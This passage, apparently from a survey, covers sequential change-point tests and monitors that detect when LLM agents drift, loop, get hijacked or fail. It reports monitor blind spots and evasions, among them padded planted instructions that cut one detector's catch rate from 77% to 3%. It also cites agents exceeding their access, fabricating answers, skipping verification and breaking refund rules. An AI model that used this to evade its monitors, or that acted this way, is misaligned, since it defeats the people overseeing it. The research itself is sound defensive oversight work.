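The methods so far all need to know how the agent will behave after the shift. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, removed that requirement. Their algorithm tracks the probability of each possible run length, the number of steps since the last change. For each run length, it also keeps an estimate of current behaviour based only on the steps in that run. When a new score arrives, the algorithm:

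1. Calculates how probable the new score was under each estimate.
2. Multiplies the probability of each run length by the result.
3. Moves a share H of every run's probability to run length zero and lengthens each run by one step for the rest.
4. Rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and updates the estimates.

After a shift from 5% to 40% risky calls, the estimates based on long runs predict the new scores badly, so probability moves from long runs to short ones. The alarm should use the probability that the current run is short, say under 20 steps. The probability of run length zero can't signal a change if H is constant, because step 3 then takes the same share from every run and the result always equals H, whatever the scores are.

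The computation per step grows with the length of the episode, although Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is negligible. A more serious limitation for oversight is that the method compares the agent with its own recent past, not with acceptable behaviour. It will therefore flag an improvement as readily as a deterioration, and it will find no change in an episode that was bad from the first step.

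### Repeating an ordinary test

A simpler approach is to compare the average of recent scores with the baseline after every step, using a standard significance test. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that this can fail badly, though it studies language models that grade other models' answers, so its data are grades rather than agent steps. Li had a grader repeatedly score answers that humans had already rated, and tracked the gap between the two ratings. After each new reading, a z-test (a standard test for a difference in averages) compared a rolling window of recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level.

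In streams where nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. In the 60 streams per dataset that did contain a change, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 streams from the first dataset and 10 from the second. The test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance, but the monitor ran the test hundreds of times and stopped at the first positive result.

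E-processes avoid this problem. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average, under acceptable behaviour, is at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the baseline at fair odds. If the baseline is true, no strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms:

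P( E ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

The simplest e-process is the product of all likelihood ratios since step 1. If the agent's behaviour never changes, an e-process has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 100, however often the operator checks it.

Li's e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams, within its limit of 10%. When Li replaced the grader with a slightly more lenient model, the e-process detected the change in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other. A Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, also stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the same change in only 8% and 40% of streams. The e-process clearly did better on these streams, but this doesn't prove it would beat CUSUM on agents, because the performance of a CUSUM-type test depends heavily on how closely it matches the shift that occurs.

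### Detecting a bad episode and detecting a change

An e-process that starts once, at step 1, tests the episode as a whole rather than testing for a change. In its simplest form, the product of likelihood ratios, it compares an episode that is acceptable throughout with one that is bad throughout. It is therefore slow to detect a late shift. After 100 acceptable steps in the running example, the logarithm of the product is about −33. To reach log 100, or 4.6, it must gain about 38, which takes around 68 steps at 0.56 per step. CUSUM needs about eight steps because it has discarded the evidence from before the onset.

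The gambler can reduce this loss by betting less when the baseline appears to hold. Li's e-process sets each stake from the results so far, so it loses little while nothing changes. This can also delay detection of a late shift, because many of the results used to set the stake come from before the shift.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, built a test of whole episodes for agents. A separate verifier model scores the episode after each action, and the test compares how probable the scores so far are in episodes that fail and in episodes that succeed:

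Mₜ = p( s₁, …, sₜ | failure ) / p( s₁, …, sₜ | success )

E-valuator estimates this ratio with a separate classifier for each step, trained on past episodes. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give the threshold. With estimated ratios, a variant of that threshold produced more false alarms than its limit allowed on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using held-out successful episodes.

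On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, E-valuator caught 78% of failing episodes and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones, within the permitted 40%. Using the verifier's raw score caught 84% of failing episodes but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. On a set of maths problems, stopping the episodes E-valuator flagged early retained 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens.

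E-valuator may avoid the simple product's 68-step delay, because its classifiers use the whole sequence of scores and could learn that a late drop matters. But it predicts whether the final answer will be wrong, not whether the agent's behaviour has changed. It should therefore flag an agent that was confused from the start, even if its behaviour never changed. It could also miss an agent that stops running tests at step 200 but still delivers a working program.

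It is also unclear how much the test gains by accumulating evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a rule that raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses a calibrated threshold. On maths problems, the rule caught about as many wrong solutions as the test and flagged them earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues had tested a similar rule on HotpotQA and found that it caught only 36% of failures. The quality of the scores probably explains much of the disagreement, because accumulating evidence adds little when a single score is already decisive. Schirmer and colleagues' maths scores came from a model trained to judge individual steps of a solution, while the HotpotQA scores came from a general model asked to state a probability.

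An e-process can also serve as a change-point test if the monitor starts a new one at every step. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) combines these processes by taking either their sum, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or their maximum, as in CUSUM. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps. The paper also shows how to limit the chance of any false alarm in an endless stream by giving the processes starting weights that add up to at most 1, but the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the step at which the change occurs.

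### When the shifted behaviour is unknown

In the running example, p₁ is set to the shifted agent's true rate of risky calls, 40% of steps. In practice, p₁ is a guess. If the baseline is right, a wrong guess does not weaken the guarantee on false alarms, but it can make the monitor much slower. Suppose the real rate after the shift is 25%. The sum then gains only 0.18 per step on average, so the delay is about 26 steps, compared with 20 for a monitor designed for 25%. If the real rate is below about 18%, the sum falls on average even after the shift, so the monitor raises an alarm only when risky calls happen to cluster. For a shift to 15%, three times the acceptable rate, the alarm takes about 50 steps on average with h = 4.6, and much longer with a higher threshold.

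Errors in the baseline are more dangerous. If acceptable agents actually make risky calls in 10% of steps, the average likelihood ratio is 1.37 instead of 1 and the guarantee fails. Raising the threshold still reduces false alarms, but multiplying e^h by 100 lengthens the mean time between them only about tenfold.

When p₁ is unknown, the monitor can choose, at every step, the shifted behaviour that best fits the recent scores. Xie and colleagues call this the generalised likelihood ratio method. Its main drawback is that the monitor usually has to re-examine past scores instead of updating a single number, so practical versions look back over a limited window.

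Averaging over several guesses adds less delay. An operator might run four Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, for rates of 15%, 25%, 40% and 80%, and raise an alarm when their average reaches the threshold. Shin and colleagues prove that such an average keeps the guarantee on false alarms. The average is always at least a quarter of the largest statistic, so the alarm needs at most log 4, or 1.4, extra units of evidence. For a shift to 40%, that takes two or three more steps.

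Often the monitor has no probabilities at all, only a number that tends to rise after a shift. The operator can then standardise the number and subtract a margin k, known as the slack:

Wₜ = max( 0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k )

Here Zₜ is the distance of the new reading from its usual value, in units of its usual spread. For normally distributed scores whose average rises by δ of these units, the log-likelihood ratio is δ · (Zₜ − δ/2). The right slack is therefore δ/2, half the shift the operator wants to detect.

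Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) used this form in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* to find adversarial suffixes, strings that an algorithm appends to a harmful request so that a model complies. Their score is the model's next-token entropy, which is high when many different tokens could plausibly come next. They took the baseline from the entropy over the system prompt and ran the sum over the user's message. On LLaMA-2-7B, an older open-weight model, the method had an AUROC of 0.88 on 1,012 attacks and as many harmless prompts. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is, had an AUROC of 0.46 because they had matched the two sets on it. The alarm fell inside the suffix in 79.6% of cases, compared with 17–46% for perplexity over short windows.

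Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a slack of zero in their main experiments, which is risky in a long episode. With nothing pulling it down before the change, the sum wanders and will eventually cross any threshold, a problem that *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* also describes. A single prompt may end before this happens, but an agent can produce text for hours. A slack of −0.5 gave even better results on their prompts, but the sum then tends to rise on ordinary text. Either setting should be tested on full-length episodes before it is used in an agent monitor. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to records of an agent's activity.

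Itkin measured how much an imperfect score delays detection. The task was to detect the token at which a model starts to make claims that its source text does not support. In theory, Itkin's features contain enough information for a delay of about 1.3 tokens, at an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best learned detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

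Itkin attributes most of this gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the available divergence. A comparison between the learned detector and a simple one that judged each token separately also found that most of the improvement came from a better score, while accumulation over time accounted for about a quarter of the reduction in delay. As in Schirmer and colleagues' comparison, improving the score seems to matter more than refining the test. Accumulation should still help more when an agent's individual steps are ambiguous, as with the skipped test runs.

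### When steps depend on each other

The guarantee that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h steps assumes independent steps, and an agent's steps are not independent. Suppose 5% of steps in acceptable episodes are still risky, but risky calls always come in groups of three because one routine clean-up needs three commands. With h = 4.6, every group sets off the alarm. The groups come about once every 60 steps, so the mean time to a false alarm is about 60 steps, which is below the guaranteed minimum of 100 and far below the 860 for independent steps.

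Xie and colleagues give the standard correction, which is to replace each probability with the probability given everything that has happened so far:

evidence at step t = log( p₁(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p₀(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

After the first command of a clean-up, the baseline already predicts the next two, so they should add almost nothing to the running total. A real shift might instead appear as risky calls outside any clean-up. Under some technical conditions, this version of CUSUM keeps its guarantee, and its detection delay approaches the shortest possible as the false-alarm limit gets stricter.

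*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM on entropy to decide when a model has reasoned long enough. It argues, more optimistically, that the classical guarantees remain reliable approximations despite the dependence between steps. But the results that Xie and colleagues describe rely on conditional probabilities, and the clean-up example shows how far the ordinary version can miss its guarantee, so without a correction an operator should treat e^h as a rough guide.

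E-detectors don't require full knowledge of how the agent's steps depend on each other. Their guarantee on false alarms holds if, at every step, the expected multiplier given everything so far is at most 1. In the running example, the multipliers of 8 and 0.63 meet this condition whenever the chance of a risky call is at most 5%, whatever came before. Within that limit, the agent can be far more cautious in some phases than in others, and its steps can depend on each other in complicated ways. The clean-up routine violates the condition because, after its first command, the chance of another risky call is 100%.

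Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much from season to season for a standard model. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points and that the team lost by at least one point on average before any improvement. They set the test to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

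A legitimate change of phase also violates the condition on the expected multiplier. If 20% of steps are risky during a file clean-up the user asked for, the expected multiplier rises to 2.1, and the evidence for a shift grows quickly unless the monitor uses a 20% baseline for that phase.

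## Monitoring what the agent says and does

A change-point test can detect only changes that affect its score, so whoever builds a monitor must first decide what to measure. Telemetry is the easiest data to collect. It is everything an operator can record from outside the model: its text, tool calls, errors, timings and sometimes token probabilities. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the researchers knew that every run had failed, so they could spot such evidence much more easily than a live monitor could.

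Some signals, such as an error message or a repeated call, need no interpretation. Others require reading the record in light of the task. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also makes this distinction. A simple program can compute the first kind of signal with very little compute, while interpreting the record usually takes a second language model.

### The order of tool calls

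Many agents do the same job again and again, so their tool calls follow a pattern. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns this pattern from logs of normal work and flags departures from it. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then queries one or more departments.

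TraceAegis sorts these tools into levels by the order in which they occur. Tools on the same level can come in any order, so it is normal to ask orthopaedics before or after psychiatry. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each short sequence occurs, for example that a complaint about a knee or an arm precedes a referral to orthopaedics. The system flags a new record if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one whose conditions do not hold, such as a referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain.

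Using DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal records from the clinic agent and 93% of those from a procurement agent. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 3% and 7% of the normal records. DeepSeek-V3 without the learned pattern caught 78% and 76% of the abnormal ones. In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had tampered with. In one, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the verification step. Checking each step separately would probably have missed this, since only the order was wrong.

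The normal records averaged about five tool calls for the clinic agent and nine for the procurement agent. A coding agent that takes hundreds of steps rarely repeats the same sequence, so most unfamiliar sequences in its log would be legitimate. Sequence profiling therefore suits fixed workflows, where it can reveal a skipped check, a reversed order or a tool that doesn't belong in the workflow.

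Detectors that read the sequence of tool calls depend on the tools staying the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on synthetic agent records and then hid tool names from them. When every tool was known, a detector that read the call sequence had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for one that ignored tool names. Once about half of the calls went to unfamiliar tools, the sequence detector no longer outperformed the other, and with no familiar tools its AUROC fell to 0.674.

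### Repetition and errors

Loops are probably the easiest shift to recognise from outside. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count step t as a repeat when both the tool call aₜ and its result rₜ match those of an earlier step:

(aₜ, rₜ) = (aᵢ, rᵢ) for some i < t

Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of the runs with at least one repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of the runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. Because more than half of that model's runs with a repeat still succeeded, a single repeat should raise the score but should not trigger an alarm on its own.

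Working systems wait for more repetitions before they flag a loop. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a check that stores a fingerprint of the tool name and arguments for each of the last 20 calls and catches stuck loops within three repetitions. The fingerprint leaves out the result, so an agent that runs the same test command after every edit could trigger the check. Even the stricter definition in *DeLoop* would count those test runs as repeats if the output were "all passed" each time.

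Repetition can also result from compaction. When Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B summarise its history, the share of runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. They then deleted the record of the agent's latest completed call from 300 compacted histories. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. A burst of repeats straight after compaction may mean that the agent has forgotten what it did, which calls for a different response than if it had adopted a new goal.

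An agent can go in circles without repeating itself exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, measure this by comparing the set of words W in a new text with the set W′ in each earlier one:

overlap = |W ∩ W′| / |W ∪ W′|

The repetition score is a message's highest word overlap with any earlier text. If two messages contain 50 different words between them and share 40, their overlap is 0.8. In failed episodes the score rose early and stayed high, while in successful episodes the agent kept producing new text. However, the researchers were training the model on its own recent output during each episode, which can make a model repetitive, so the contrast may be weaker in an ordinary agent with fixed weights.

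Errors are also easy to count. A series of failed tool calls suggests a broken tool or an agent that has lost track of its work, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may produce no errors.

### Wording and token uncertainty

A program can check whether an agent is still on its task by comparing the agent's text with the original instruction. It converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, and measures how closely they match. If the similarity falls, the agent may have changed its goal, or it may be on a legitimate detour. For example, an agent that has to fix an obscure library will write about things the user never mentioned.

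In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin place each piece of an agent's reasoning on a scale from broad plans to fine details and track how the reasoning moves along it. The shape of this path predicted failures of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with an AUROC of 0.89. The method did not work on the reasoning of Qwen3-30B or on a multiple-choice science test, so an operator would have to test it on the agent they want to monitor.

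Token uncertainty seems a more direct signal. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and one might expect an agent to become less certain before it goes wrong. The evidence for this is poor:

- *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) compared 250 successful and 250 failed coding episodes. The link between entropy and failure ran in one direction while the model reasoned and in the other while it wrote its tool call, so an average over both loses much of the signal.
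- In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the link also varied with the software that ran the agent, even with the same model.
- *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty partway through a long episode has limited value for predicting failure. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so doubts about the old one may not matter.

*TRACER* (2026) points out that an agent's confidence can also stay high while it loops or misuses its tools. TRACER therefore scores each step by the largest of four weighted signals: surprisal, repetition, a mismatch between the action and its result, and a gap in coordination between agent and user.

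### Dubey's monitor, step by step

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Sunny Dubey combines text, uncertainty and records of actions in a monitor that learns only from healthy episodes. It needs no examples of failure and no second language model. After each step of the agent, it does the following:

1. It turns the step into 43 numbers. Thirty-two describe the text, four summarise token surprisal, and seven record the kind of action, the time taken, the length of the output and any error. The text numbers come from three-character sequences, so they reflect spelling more than meaning.
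2. A group of small networks predicts these numbers from the earlier steps. Each is an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only the output layer learns, which takes 1.7 seconds on a set of healthy episodes.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with what happened. It does this separately for three channels: text, uncertainty and actions.
4. Each channel's prediction error, called its surprise, feeds a separate CUSUM.
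5. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three sums crosses a threshold.

The surprise q in one channel is the largest squared error among its numbers, averaged over the networks:

qₜ = averageₙ maxᵢ ( (predicted value − observed value) / usual error )²

Here n indexes the networks and i indexes the numbers in the channel. If a network's error on a number is usually 0.1 and is now 0.4, that number contributes 16. The monitor then standardises q against healthy episodes, subtracts a slack, and adds the result to the channel's CUSUM.

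Dubey records the highest sum reached in each of a separate set of healthy episodes, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these peaks, such as 5%, exceeds it.

Separate sums matter because a shift may affect only one channel. A change confined to the four uncertainty numbers would almost disappear in an average over all 43. In simulations, this design mattered more than the choice of predictor. A standard trained network with the same three sums and alarm rule did better than the echo-state networks. Someone who already has a predictor could therefore keep it and add only the sums and the alarm rule. The complete calculation takes less than a millisecond per step.

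### Which failures it caught

Dubey tested the monitor on 2,823 episodes in 25 datasets. The agents ran on three small local models (two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B) and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current models. For most tests, Dubey inserted a fault at a known step, so the onset was certain. Nine of the datasets show how detection varied across real agents:

| Inserted failure | Share of episodes detected, by dataset |
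|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine |
| Goal drift | 66–86% in four of the five datasets that contain it |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong documents | 0–20% |

The monitor works well when the agent starts to act differently. A wrong document is hard to catch because the agent may read it and carry on as it would with the right one. The goal drift in the table was also abrupt. No monitor based on surprise at single steps detected slow drift, and a measure of how consistent the agent is with its earlier behaviour detected it only weakly.

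To improve on this, Dubey added nine numbers about the content of tool results, such as whether a result resembles the query and whether its format is valid. This raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% and detection of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. The extra numbers did not improve detection in frameworks where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged.

Removing token uncertainty changed the AUROC by 0.000 in four datasets that included it. This suggests that operators whose provider does not disclose token probabilities can do without them.

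On ATBench, a public set of safe and unsafe agent records, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31% of unsafe episodes. It detected 51% of those in which the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

### It needs time after the onset

Dubey compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a single step lies from healthy steps, allowing for the way the numbers usually vary together. It has no memory, so any advantage over it should come from following the sequence. Over 1,002 episodes with inserted failures, that advantage depended on how long the episode continued after the onset:

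| Steps after onset | Gain in detection rate over the memoryless distance |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

On two datasets of short episodes, the memoryless distance ranked episodes better than the sequence monitor did. The two methods also caught partly different failures. Both detected 372 of the 1,002 failures, the sequence monitor alone detected 273, the distance alone detected 57, and neither detected the other 300.

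This limitation was serious on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs by another research group. Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 there but detected only 4.8% of failures with false alarms capped at 5%, about as many as raising alarms at random in 5% of episodes would detect. In 61% of the failed episodes, three steps or fewer remained after the onset. Only 53 of the 771 failed episodes had at least nine steps left, and among those the monitor detected 51%, against 17% for the memoryless distance.

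A policy shift halfway through a 300-step episode leaves far more room, so the 4.8% probably understates what the monitor could do there.

### Other models and natural failures

A monitor fitted to one model can be useless on another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and kinds of failure. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and 75% of healthy episodes set off an alarm. Recalibrating on healthy Llama episodes raised the AUROC to 0.885, and recalibration on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 0.794. The method can therefore be used on other models, but the operator has to collect new healthy episodes whenever the model changes.

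Failures that nobody inserted were harder to detect. Dubey ran 30 episodes at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, and 11 of them failed. The agent stopped without an answer in seven, made up a count in three, and gave an answer that its sources did not support in one. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUROC on these episodes was between 0.31 and 0.42, meaning that they tended to rank failures as healthier than successes. Even with a baseline from the same temperature, they raised false alarms in 36% of healthy episodes.

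Thirty episodes are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a reason to be cautious about the results on inserted failures. A follow-up with 55 episodes was inconclusive because it produced only two fabrications, fewer than the minimum of ten that Dubey had set in advance.

Simple rules did better. A five-line program that asks whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call caught all seven silent stops without a false alarm. On another set of episodes, Dubey compared the monitor with a program that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results:

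| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in 63 healthy episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitor | 54% | 11 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 |
| Recalculated total plus a check for required calls | 96% | 0 |

Dubey wrote these rules after looking at failures in the same set, which gives them an advantage on that set. On 120 later episodes, the unchanged rules caught 54% of failures by checking the total alone and 93% when they also checked for required calls, again without a false alarm. Dubey also uses the rules to decide when to roll back an episode. They work only if software can recompute the answer or list the required calls in advance. For the repository agent, an operator can write a rule that every edit needs a test run, but can hardly write one to check whether documentation is good.

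### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the agent's record and decides whether something is wrong. It can use context that a fixed rule would miss, such as a user's permission to skip the tests. Dubey gave this task to Gemini 2.5 Flash with 161 different prompts. It detected 55% of failures (uncertainty range 44–65%) and raised false alarms in 5% of healthy cases (2–13%).

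The judge recognised all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. The behaviour monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same dataset, so the two are worth combining. Dubey simulated calling the judge only when the monitor flagged a possible problem. With the judge's measured error rates, this needed 6% as many calls as judging every step and kept 43% of the detections. An earlier version of the simulation, which assumed that the judge detects 90% of failures, kept 82%.

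A judge's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the question it is given. Meta's AlignmentCheck shows a model the user's request and the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, and measured an AUROC of 0.930. AlignmentCheck's standard decision rule caught 90% of hijacked episodes but also flagged 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of episodes were hijacked, about nine in ten alerts would be false.

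Judges do much worse when they have to predict failures. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether an unfinished episode would fail within three more steps. On two of four benchmarks, its ranking was close to chance. The sample was small, but the difference from AlignmentCheck makes sense, since the record often shows that an action serves the wrong goal but may not yet contain any sign of a coming failure.

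Giving a monitor more text does not necessarily improve detection. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of how early monitors catch rogue agents, a judge's score for timely detection fell from 0.71 on episodes of 3–8 steps to 0.47 on those of 15–20. The judge scored 0.52 with the current step alone, 0.59 with the five preceding steps and 0.55 with the full history. Even 20 steps is short for an agent. A judge that sees only the last five steps would also need the original instruction and any standing rules to detect that the agent had stopped following one of them.

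### Training a monitor on failures

An operator with records of failed episodes can use them to train a monitor to recognise similar failures. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as an auditor that reads the record after every step and outputs "continue" or "alarm". The auditor is meant to flag the decisive error, which is the earliest step at which a correct alternative could still have led to success. An agent can make such an error without any change in its usual behaviour, for example by relying on a wrong search result, so the auditor is not strictly a detector of policy shifts.

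For this work, Zhang and colleagues built AFTraj-2K, the dataset on which Dubey's monitor detected little. It has about 2,300 episodes. Some failures were created by inserting an error into a good episode, and others occurred naturally, with several judge models agreeing on the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues first trained the auditor on pairs of records that differ by one step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. They then trained it further by rewarding it for naming a step close to the true one.

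The auditor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of good episodes and identified the right step in 59.5% of bad ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without special training raised false alarms in 43.2% and identified the right step in 54.0%. The auditor's false-alarm rate would probably be higher in real use, because Zhang and colleagues limited the good episodes to successes with no invalid tool calls or lapses in coherence, and real agents often succeed after a few mistakes. The auditor also led on an outside benchmark, Who&When, where it identified the right step in 58% of episodes, against 38% for GPT-4.1. Who&When contains only failures, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

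PrefixGuard uses a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the earlier steps forward, to estimate the probability that an episode will fail within a chosen number of steps, H. This avoids running a language model at every step. Huang and colleagues used more than 62,000 recorded episodes from four benchmarks, with only the final result of each and no labels for individual steps. They counted a step as a warning case if the episode failed and no more than H steps remained.

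With a nominal false-alarm budget of 10%, PrefixGuard detected between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings. On TerminalBench, where agents work in a command line, PrefixGuard detected 96% of failures with a horizon of three steps, with an average of 22% of the episode left. With an unlimited horizon, it detected 88%, with an average of 62% left. Older methods that learn only from successful logs warned much later. A network trained on outcomes, but shown only the name and status of each tool call, also warned much later, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the full text of the steps.

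Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, so PrefixGuard could have learned which tasks tend to fail. That would help it predict the outcome without detecting any change in the agent. Huang and colleagues did not measure its performance on new tasks or new agents.

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another, where their AUROCs were 0.47–0.52. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74–0.996 when trained on the second benchmark. The detectors had partly learned quirks of the data, such as the typical length of tool results, which an attacker can exploit. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%, although the researchers did not test whether the longer attacks would still work on the agent.

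Like E-valuator, PrefixGuard can miss an agent that breaks a rule and still completes the task. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful episodes of a retail agent against five rules, including one on where a refund may go, and found violations in 21 episodes.

### Asking the same questions on different dates

All these monitors follow an agent as it works. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead use TDKPS (Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space) to compare the same agent on separate dates. They ask each agent a fixed set of questions many times, convert the answers into embeddings and place the agents on a map where those with similar answers lie close together. The distance an agent moves between two dates measures how much its answers changed.

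To check whether the distance between the agent's answers on the two dates exceeds ordinary variation, the test pools the answers, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the distance each time. It reports a change if the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. In simulations, it wrongly reported a change in 5–10% of cases, slightly above its 5% target.

The main experiment had 99 agents, each imitating a member of the US Congress using that person's Twitter posts. At each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, every agent answered 100 questions on a topic, 25 times each. The changes clustered around the COVID-19 pandemic for questions about public health (p = 0.014, where p is the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance), but not for questions about sweets (p = 0.956).

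TDKPS can detect that an update to a model or its data has changed an agent between two dates, but it does not test for a change that starts during an episode. An operator could adapt it by copying an agent's context at steps 3 and 300 and asking both copies the same questions. With Bridgeford and Helm's settings, each copy would have to give 2,500 answers, and the comparison would miss an agent that has started to act differently but still gives the same answers.

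## Tracking activations along a known direction

An operator who runs the model can also record its activations, which may change before the agent's text or tool calls do. For every token, each of the model's layers produces activations in the form of a list of thousands of numbers. A monitor can turn such a list into a single score by measuring how far the list lies along a direction chosen in advance.

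### From two averages to a time series

To find a direction, researchers collect two kinds of response, such as normal answers and answers in which the model plays a character. They average the activations of each kind at one layer and subtract:

v = average (normal) − average (in character)

The result is a contrast direction. The score of a later step is the projection of that step's average activation h̄ₜ onto v:

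sₜ = (h̄ₜ · v) / |v|

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for normal answers and (2, 6) for answers in character. Then v = (3, −4), which has length 5. A typical normal answer scores (3 × 5 − 4 × 2)/5 = 1.4, and a typical answer in character scores −3.6. Scoring each step gives a time series, which the operator can feed into CUSUM.

A trained probe is a small classifier that reads the same activations. In its simplest form it also computes a weighted sum, which it converts into a probability:

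p = σ( w · h + b )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that best separate labelled examples. A contrast direction depends only on the two averages, so it needs no training, but it may give weight to numbers that vary widely for unrelated reasons. A probe can learn to give those numbers less weight, though it can also learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

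In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested a contrast direction on pairs of agent records with identical messages and actions. One record in each pair was unsafe only because the tool description lacked some information. In general-purpose models, the direction ranked the unsafe record higher in up to 98% of pairs. For their finished monitor, TACIT, they trained a probe.

### The Assistant Axis

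Chat models normally play one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to that character. Three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model checked whether the model had adopted the role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model's normal answers minus the average over the roles it fully adopted, so a high projection means the model is acting like its usual self.

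Two checks support this reading. A standard method that finds the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the normal answers, gave a similar result. The researchers also shifted the activations along the axis while the models were writing. Shifting them away from the assistant end made a model more likely to claim another identity, and shifting them towards that end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a harmful character.

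Lu and colleagues then had other models play the users in 100 conversations per subject, each lasting up to 15 turns. In coding and writing conversations, the projection fell slightly but stayed in the normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, it drifted far towards the other end. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user. The published curves are again averages, so they don't show whether individual conversations drifted gradually or jumped.

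The projection stays stable during coding, so monitoring it in a coding agent produces few false alarms. But it could miss bad changes in behaviour, because an agent can probably stop running tests or delete the wrong folder while still sounding like a helpful assistant.

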